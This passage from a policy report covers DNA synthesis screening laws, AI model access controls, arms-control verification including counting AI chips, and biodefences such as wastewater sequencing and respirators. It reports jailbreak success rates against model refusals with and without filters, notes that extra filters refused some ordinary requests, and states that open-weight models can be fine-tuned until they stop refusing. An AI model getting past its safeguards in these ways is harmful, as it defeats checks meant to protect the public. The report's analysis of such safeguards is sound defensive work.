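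| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States |
| How officials check | NIST tests screening systems and suppliers | Audits, plus test orders at random intervals |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years, plus liability under the False Claims Act | $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for an organisation |
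| How long it lasts | Until a president changes it | Until Congress changes it |

S. 3741 would also set up a confidential way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers, which no company can do alone. But the bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so its rules wouldn't apply to an American company's sales abroad, though export controls still would.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, may reach further, since its official title refers to the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce". It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in January. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills into one that covers foreign as well as American customers, and to pass it early in its next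 term. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on screening. House leaders listed it for a vote in July. The money matters because NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding.

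Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, which co-organised the letter. The AI companies may sincerely worry about biological attacks, but they also benefit if governments put the main safeguard on DNA synthesis rather than on their own products.

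### Britain, the EU and New Zealand

Britain published voluntary guidance for both customers and suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act, which would require screening, reports of suspicious transactions, and built-in checks in machines that make DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

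The EU's penalties could be much larger than the American ones. The draft allows fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so a company with revenue of $300 million could face a $15 million fine. That is twenty times the maximum in the Senate bill, though the difference could be smaller if American courts applied that maximum to each violation separately.

New Zealand's government included a screening requirement in its Gene Technology Bill, but the bill stalled because of disputes over genetically modified organisms, not screening.

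China has the most suppliers and no national rule, although some of its largest companies, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, which allows them to influence foreign suppliers. IFP describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This is only one case, but the incentive should be stronger once certification is backed by penalties.

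### What screening costs

Checking sequences is cheap because free software does it. Checking customers costs more because somebody has to look up their employer, publications and any sanctions. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and a reviewer with AI cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

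A British analysis found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, and a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, projects a broadly similar ratio for the United States. But the benefits come from preventing pandemics, and they are much less certain than the costs because estimates of how likely a deliberate pandemic is vary enormously.

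Controls burden small suppliers most, because a large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest firms, and suggest encouraging independent companies that screen on behalf of small suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues argue that suppliers in poorer countries may give up altogether if they have to start with the most advanced system. They recommend starting with basic checks and adding others later.

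S. 3741 would let suppliers offer accredited universities and similar institutions a faster review, which makes sense for most orders but leaves start-ups, community laboratories and many foreign scientists waiting longer. The bill would also do little about insiders, because a scientist at an Army laboratory, as Bruce Ivins was, would pass almost any customer check. Its proposal to exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks is a fairer way to reduce delays because it depends on what is ordered, not on who orders it.

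Sentinel Bio is extending its work to live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. Each would need similar customer checks, which could increase the burden on honest users.

### AI models on their developers' servers

The strongest AI models run on computers that their developers control, and customers use them over the internet. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, so they are scarce and have few suppliers. But they aren't necessary for misuse, because people hacked computers and made poisons long before language models existed. Limiting access to a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. The uplift trials of 2025 found that models helped people a little with laboratory work and much more with tasks done on a computer.

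Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate filters that scan conversations and block them. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, 86% of automated attempts to get past a model's refusals succeeded without such filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3,800 in every million, and needed about 24% more computing. The extra refusals would probably be concentrated among biologists and others whose normal work resembles what the filters are designed to block.

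Monitoring means looking for signs of misuse in customers' activity and closing accounts. It can catch people whom refusals miss, but sometimes only after they have done harm. Anthropic stopped the activist targeting European organisations only after at least 14 break-ins. Monitoring also depends on the company running it properly, and Anthropic failed to apply its biological filters to its contractors' conversations for almost a year.

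Most customers can open an account with an AI developer using little more than an email address and a payment card. Some companies ask for more before giving access to their strongest models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring identity documents from organisations that wanted to use some of its models through its programming interface. Resellers weaken these checks because the developer sees only the reseller's account. Anthropic found that people in restricted countries had used Claude through resellers.

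Restricted release goes further by offering a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. This gives defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers have the same tool. The advantage lasts only until another company releases a comparable model without those limits. Restricted release also favours large organisations, because a bank or software company is easier to vet than an independent security researcher, who may be just as good at finding flaws.

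An AI developer that refuses more requests may lose customers to one that refuses fewer, the same problem DNA suppliers faced before 2024. The computing cost of the filters is also a greater burden for a small developer.

The equipment used to train AI models is easier to control than the models themselves. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Such controls can slow a state or company that wants to train its own model, but they do little to stop an individual from using a finished one, because using a model takes far less computing power than training it.

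### Models that anyone can download

The developer can't enforce any of these limits on an open-weight model, because people run it on their own or rented computers. The model may still refuse some requests, but users can train it further until it stops refusing, and they can run it without filters. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Companies that rent out powerful computers could check their customers, but they often can't see what a customer is running.

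The developer can still keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, which means removing certain material from the text the model learns from. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained small models without material related to biological threats. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they had not learned most of the missing knowledge even after extensive further training on related text. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does less against a person who already has the right documents.

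The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It released the model in October 2026, and the weights became public on 4 November. The Next Web reported in October that the filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

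Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming, which customers want the model to do well. Specialised biological knowledge is probably easier to separate, as results from the smaller models suggest. Filtering also hinders honest users, since people who repair software need to find the same flaws as attackers.

Only a handful of biological design tools have any similar safeguards, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. One is Evo, a family of models trained on genomes, whose makers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

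## When can states agree not to build a weapon?

States can agree not to build a weapon if they want the same outcome and can check on one another without revealing too much. Inspections can provide the confidence that was missing in the earlier arms-race example, where two states could end up armed even though both preferred restraint. But inspectors who look closely enough to detect cheating may also learn where a country's defences are weak or how its companies make their products.

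Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology affect how hard this problem is. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they put it, and how quickly they could convert it. When it is low, a state can cheat in plain sight, so other states need to inspect more closely.

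The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspections reveal more when integration is high. An inspector who searches a drone factory for banned armed drones will also learn how the country makes its other drones.

### Four combinations

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. Some of these changed over time, so the study has 29 cases. The table gives one example of each combination, and its last column shows how many of the 29 cases have that combination.

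| Example | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Range of uses | What states agreed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | US-Soviet limits, at first without inspections | 2 |
| Warships | Yes | Wide | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspections | 16 |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrow | Ban for most countries, with inspections | 6 |
| Satellites and spacecraft, from the 1970s | No | Wide | No limits on anti-satellite weapons | 5 |

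Warships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so spies could see what a shipyard was building. The naval treaties still collapsed when Japan left them in 1936, which shows that a state may abandon a treaty even when others can check compliance.

Nuclear technology is hard to check from outside because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But it has few links to other industries, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, though they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

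Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating but can't accept what the inspections would reveal. Five cases fall into it: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention.

Long-range missiles show how a change in technology can make an agreement easier. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed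 on limits in 1972. The deal may also have been easier because American spy satellites had improved and the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missile numbers.

Spacecraft became harder to classify as weapons or non-weapons over time. The first satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up any inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a banned weapon. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

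The space talks are better evidence for the theory. The same two governments signed a new missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling, so bad relations can't fully explain why those talks stalled. But there are only five cases, Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and few governments have had much reason to limit motor vehicles.

Vaynman and Volpe say that technology makes agreement between states easier or harder, other things being equal, but that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter.

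The theory works less well for chemical and biological weapons, which get the same scores. In both cases, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the weapons belong to specialised military units, and the civilian industries are enormous. Yet the chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one doesn't. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to differences between the companies. By the 1990s, chemical firms were used to government inspectors and had relatively few secrets left to lose, while biotechnology firms were making new discoveries and fiercely resisted inspections. This explanation is convincing, but it relies more on politics and timing than on the two properties, so the theory is better at identifying obstacles to agreement than at predicting which ones states will overcome.

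### Three treaties compared

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1968 | 1993 | 1972 |
| What it bans | Nuclear weapons, for every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Making, holding or using chemical weapons | Making or holding biological agents without a peaceful justification, and weapons to deliver them |
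| How members check | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material | A permanent organisation with about 500 staff inspects military and industrial sites | Yearly declarations, which many members don't make, and complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Worst known failure | North Korea left and built bombs | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining | The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing |

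The nuclear treaty has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty isn't the only reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons, since Germany, Japan and others could also rely on American protection.

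IAEA inspectors originally focused on the nuclear material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear bomb programme while they were inspecting its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

Once a breach is found, states still have to decide how to respond. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors.

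The treaty also commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but that commitment looks weak. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the risk of spying through "managed access", which lets inspectors enter any site but allows their hosts to lock up documents and cover sensitive equipment. Each year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects roughly 240 of the about 5,000 industrial sites that qualify. That averages one visit per site about every 20 years, although inspectors visit the riskiest sites more often. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none is known to have done so. A government that demanded one and found nothing would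 look foolish, and its target might retaliate with a demand of its own.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013 after the Ghouta attack, didn't give up all of its weapons. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Britain also blames Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury, which Russia denies. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, according to Vaynman and Volpe, though Israel has signed but not ratified it.

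### The Soviet Union's secret programme

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out inspections. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors, and the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons, thought the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating.

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. Its institutes did some real medical research, which gave scientists a plausible reason to work with dangerous microbes. Military laboratories ran their own programme alongside it, and officials kept large plants ready to start production in wartime. Estimates based partly on defectors' accounts put the total workforce at about 60,000.

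Soviet leaders' reasons for cheating are still uncertain. Some officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. If so, both governments might have preferred a world without biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had no way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

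Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme, at first thought the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the plant on a single day, and animals had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat could not easily produce that pattern. The team published its findings in 1994, two years after Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

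The rest of the programme became known mainly through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts hid equipment and denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

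In 1992 Yeltsin ordered the work to stop, and Russia agreed to further visits. But it never opened its military biological laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The treaty's procedures played almost no part in exposing the largest known breach. Still, the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors can learn something even under hostile conditions, at least when the programme is that big and they already have a defector's account.

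Vaynman and Volpe wonder whether no treaty might have been better than such a flawed one. That seems too pessimistic, because the Soviet programme began before the treaty, and a ban gave Britain and the United States firmer grounds for demanding access. But the treaty may have made some Western officials less suspicious than they should have been.

### Why the biological treaty still has no inspectors

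From 1995 a group of members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a system of inspections to the treaty. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which would have required declarations from important laboratories, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the system wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would weaken export controls, and that visits could expose company secrets and research on defences against biological weapons. In December the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

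In *Proving the Negative*, an article about lessons for AI, Daley (2026) agrees with Vaynman and Volpe that the technology made the politics harder. But he points out that ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls also caused the talks to fail.

The American objection had some merit. A small laboratory can remove the evidence quickly, and even UN inspectors with far stronger powers struggled at Iraq's Al Hakam plant. But inspections can be worth having even if they miss some violators. Under inspection, the Soviet Union would have had to lie about dozens of sites and thousands of staff, year after year, and any contradiction could have prompted another visit. The United States probably also resisted partly to keep projects such as Clear Vision, its recreation of a Soviet bomblet, away from foreign inspectors.

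Talks resumed in a different form in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including measures on compliance and verification, according to a US government statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. In December 2024 the group couldn't agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, which are less contentious than inspections. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. AI might help analysts find contradictions in declarations, trade records and scientific papers, but it can't show them what happens in a laboratory that supplies no data.

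The convention still had no standing inspection system in August 2026, Daley notes. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

### Can states count computers?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Armed forces and companies can use the same models, outsiders can't tell military from civilian use by looking at the hardware, and giving them access to the software could reveal secrets about almost anything. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage.

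The computing centres that train the largest models are easier to observe because they need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling equipment. Daley places them somewhere between missile silos and biology, because they are visible but the same centre may serve companies, scientists and spies.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI. They divide the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically possible, because a few companies make nearly all the important parts, and inspectors could shut down a data centre as a last resort. They don't consider whether governments would accept this, which could well be the harder question.

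Finding hidden chips is already difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings that held only about 15% of the total, though it limited its search to large sites it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

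Satellites are good at finding large computing centres. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt centre holds the equivalent of about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A centre with 100 such chips fits inside a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites probably can't distinguish AI centres from other data centres, so someone would still have to look inside.

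How much this matters depends on the limit states choose. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10^24, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden centre would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | 10^24 calculations | 10^25 calculations | 10^27 calculations |
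|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Governments would find a high limit easier to enforce. Anyone breaking the highest limit would need a data centre so large that satellites would probably find it, while 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed the lowest within a month. But as training methods improve, dangerous models will need fewer calculations, and the limit would have to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

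*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check restrictions on research as well as chips. Few people can currently advance the most capable models, which makes checking easier, but AI systems may soon do much of this research. Checking ideas and experiments would also be much more like inspecting biological research than counting missiles.

### Looking inside the centres

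Existing technology is enough for inspectors to start visiting declared computing centres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

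The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but they work only if somebody is willing to talk. The West learned about Biopreparat this way, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up one missile but let it keep another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will do harm. Inspectors can measure the number of chips and the power they use, so an agreement about the size of training runs is easier to check than one about what the resulting models can do. But a limit on training would miss the new abilities that some models gain by doing more computing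 when they answer a question.

Daley worries most about a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, though neither number came from a scientific measurement. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that most needed inspections.

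His partial remedy is to design monitoring equipment that reports whether a centre is complying and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected country see what the equipment has recorded. As an example, he imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. He means this as a demanding test case rather than a blueprint, because a real agreement would also need cooperation from other countries that host chips. Both countries would give up less than under a ban, since they could keep developing AI. But a government that expected a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to tell its rival about training runs in advance.

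### Autonomous weapons

Governments have made slower progress on weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop international rules within two years. A group of government experts will write the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

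About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

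A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to check, because a software update could turn a drone that a person steers into one that picks its own targets. But the talks are a poor test of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because some of the countries that make the weapons openly want to keep developing them, and better inspections wouldn't change their minds.

Rules about use may be easier to achieve than a ban on possession. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Members of the same convention set a precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness without setting up inspections. That ban has largely held, but armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they now have for drones.

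Supporters of binding rules could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, including Poland and Finland, began to withdraw because they feared an attack. A treaty without the main military powers can still discourage use of a weapon, but its members may leave when they feel threatened.

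### What treaties do about individuals

Arms-control treaties bind governments, so they restrict individuals mainly by requiring governments to pass criminal laws. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both require member states to prohibit private people from doing what the state has promised not to do.

These laws have sometimes come late or covered too little. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan when Aum Shinrikyo did it. Parliament banned it only in April 1995, a month after the subway attack. The United States signed the biological convention in 1972 but passed a criminal law on biological weapons only in 1990. Even that law was little use against Larry Wayne Harris, who had plague bacteria, because prosecutors would have had to show that he intended to use them as a weapon.

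In April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan's televised confession, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended these duties to every UN member, including countries that never joined the treaties. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for such people to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help or finance someone who does. They must also secure dangerous materials and control their borders and exports.

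A committee of the Security Council reviews countries' reports with help from a small group of experts. It cannot punish a government that does too little, and many poorer countries lack the inspectors, laboratories and customs officers needed to enforce the rules. The resolution is weakest where a government is complicit, as Pakistan's may have been in Khan's sales.

Criminal laws probably do little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack. They are mainly useful because they let police act on a tip before anybody is hurt, as they did against the Arkansas ricin maker Jason Clampit. Resolution 1540 does not mention synthetic DNA or AI models, so a government could meet its duties under the resolution without requiring any company to screen its customers.

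## How much can defences do if prevention fails?

A defence can work even when nobody knows who the attacker is. A good respirator filters an airborne agent in much the same way whether it came from a state's weapon, a lone attacker or a laboratory leak. Defences like this don't require anyone to watch or vet people, so they avoid most objections to surveillance. They can also help against natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

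Defences could do a great deal against epidemics, but governments have put few of them fully in place. Software defences do less than they could because people repair flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Defences do very little against a large nuclear attack.

### Defences against any germ

Most vaccines and many drugs work against one organism or a small group. *The four pillars*, an essay on biodefence, argues that preparing for a list of organisms will fail against a determined attacker, who can pick one that isn't on the list or alter one that is. It argues instead for defences based on what any germ must do to cause a catastrophe. The germ must get into people's bodies, most easily through the lungs, and must spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it. Detection, protective equipment and cleaner buildings should therefore work against organisms that nobody has foreseen.

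### Early detection

Most wastewater programmes test for a list of known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect an organism nobody expected. A sample from a treatment plant pools the waste of thousands of people and doesn't identify individuals.

The CASPER network sequenced wastewater from 27 American sites, serving 13 million people, between December 2023 and December 2025 (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*). Its results tracked the trends that standard tests showed for COVID-19 and flu, but they have taken about 14 days to arrive. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in that time. SecureBio, a CASPER partner, says in *Building a three day early warning* that the OpenAI Foundation has given it $17.2 million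 to cut the delay to three days. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, and says the grant places no limits on what it publishes about them.

The cost of detecting a virus by sequencing wastewater depends on the virus and on how early the system has to find it. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimates the yearly cost for a single site. The estimates are ranges because the earlier studies that supplied the data differed.

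| Type of virus | Found once 1% of people have had it | Found once 0.01% have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a stomach bug | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like COVID-19 | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like COVID-19, using a kit that picks out known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The kit makes detection far cheaper, but it may miss a virus its makers didn't anticipate, and an attacker might choose such a virus. The percentages also refer only to people whose sewage the system samples. An outbreak that starts in another city could be much larger by the time anyone finds it.

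Sequencing helps most with diseases that spread quietly, as HIV did for decades before doctors noticed it. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) modelled three approaches: sampling the environment, giving people wearable sensors, and testing those with symptoms. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, but its advantage shrank when the disease spread quickly or made most infected people ill, because patients then soon turn up at clinics anyway.

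Public money for wastewater testing has been unreliable. The national programme of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which mostly looks for known diseases, covers more than 1,300 treatment plants serving 147 million people. The CDC built it with more than $500 million in temporary funding. A law signed in February 2026 seemed to secure the programme for the year, but ASM warned that the CDC would have no money for it after 30 September. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the programme's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. By late June, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), a House subcommittee had recognised a request for dedicated funding, but Congress had not yet granted it. For comparison, IFP proposes a federal sequencing system that would cost up to $100 million a year.

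### Respirators

*The four pillars* favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. A typical one lets in less than 1% of particles, costs under $50, works for six months on the same filters and can be stored for more than ten years. If everyone wore one that also filtered exhaled air, germs would pass through two filters between one person and the next, cutting exposure about 10,000-fold.

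Disposable N95 masks are cheaper but less protective. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey of Californians in which wearing an N95 was associated with 83% lower odds of testing positive for COVID-19, and wearing a surgical mask with 66% lower odds. People in the survey chose for themselves whether to wear masks, so these reductions may partly reflect other precautions they took. ALLFED, a non-profit that plans for global disasters, cites an analysis that found N95s wouldn't keep indoor workers safe from a disease as infectious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu.

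RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) estimates that between 5.3 million and 85.7 million American workers would need protection, depending on which jobs count as vital and who can work from home. At $50 each, their respirators would cost between $265 million and $4.3 billion. *The four pillars* suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, but that is under $17 each, below the lowest price in its own comparison. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

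The US emergency stockpile held mostly foreign-made disposable masks in 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies*, 2025). American manufacturers can make about 435 million N95s a year, slightly less than routine demand, and say they could reach 1.5 billion in an emergency (Textile World, *AMMA*, 2026). Even that would give 30 million workers only about one new mask each per week. France looks better prepared. Its government said in May 2026 that its mask reserve would last at least three months (Erkul Dayanc, *France says mask stock sufficient for 'at least 3 months'*, 2026).

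### Cleaner air

Cleaning a building's air protects everyone inside, including people who won't wear a mask. Filters remove particles, and far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin. In a British experiment published in 2022, these lamps cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%.

It is less clear how many infections clean air prevents. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, tested a different kind of ultraviolet unit. Its main comparison found no significant fall in respiratory infections, though another analysis suggested a modest one. People also catch diseases in rooms without the equipment, so a trial in a few rooms probably understates the effect of installing it across a whole city. Nobody has tested that.

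Defences don't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and respirators and cleaner air each halve transmission. The average then falls to 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. With a disease like measles, in which one case can lead to about 15 others, the same measures would only reduce that number to nearly four, and the outbreak would keep growing.

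### Vaccines

In 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. Testing and production took much longer, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, nearly eleven months after the genome appeared. The international vaccine fund CEPI wants to cut that time to 100 days.

That would be a great achievement, but it might still be too slow on its own. If cases of a disease doubled every three days unchecked, one case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but vaccines still depend on other defences to slow the spread until they are ready.

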